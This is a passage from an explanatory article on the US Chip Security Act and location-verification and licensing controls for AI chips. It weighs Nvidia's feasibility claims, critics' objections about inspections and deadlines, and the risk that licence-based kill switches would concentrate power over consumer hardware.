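Nvidia belongs to that association but has taken a different position in private, according to Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about it.

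In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A tool for willing customers is easier to build than one that smugglers can't deceive. Foster and the trade group may both be partly right, since Nvidia could probably add a basic location check soon, but nobody has shown how well it would withstand an attack.

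Other critics find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company that knows the date could move evidence off-site. This objection seems right, because the value of inspecting a small sample depends on the company not knowing which chips inspectors will check. Rehman also points out that the first deadline grew from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the law takes effect.

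### Who could switch the chips off?

An expiring licence lets whoever issues it disable the chip by not renewing it. A government could use this against a hostile army's data centre, but also against a critic's computer. If the licensing service failed by accident, it could stop honest customers' chips. A data-centre operator could negotiate for spare licences and emergency support, but someone with a home computer would have little bargaining power.

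Aarne and Petrie's distinction between verification and enforcement partly answers this objection. A chip used only for verification has no off switch, and fixed rules prevent an authority from singling out one user. They also propose requiring several approvers to agree on any rule change, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. These safeguards make more sense in a treaty between governments than in a home. Verification depends on penalizing people who refuse to prove what they did, so a government that applied it to personal computers would have to monitor its own citizens.

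Foreign buyers have another reason for distrust because they can't easily tell whether a control has a hidden second purpose. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest making designs open and having engineers justify every choice in a detailed international review. Rival groups of countries could also each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. This might raise the cost of protection from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both sides would still need a way to trust the enclosure around the processors, perhaps by putting one country's enclosure inside another's.

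The US bill includes no such international arrangement. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection to the wider set of chip measures in July. Allied customers could also choose non-American chips if they feared US control. The June amendment accounts for this risk by letting the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness.

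American lawmakers have similar worries about foreign hardware. The December defence bill would ban Chinese vehicles from the United States until at least 2042, and an earlier US rule restricted them on the grounds that drivers' data could reach China. A European driver could have the same concern about an American car whose AI chip needed regular permission from Washington.

The danger of concentrated power is much greater with consumer chips than with data-centre chips. Limits on data centres mostly affect large companies, which have the lawyers to challenge a decision in court. A licence for every graphics card would give one authority influence over what hundreds of millions of people, including journalists and political opponents, run at home. Requiring several approvers would help only if they remained independent, and a future government could try to replace them and use the hardware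 already in people's homes to enforce new rules.
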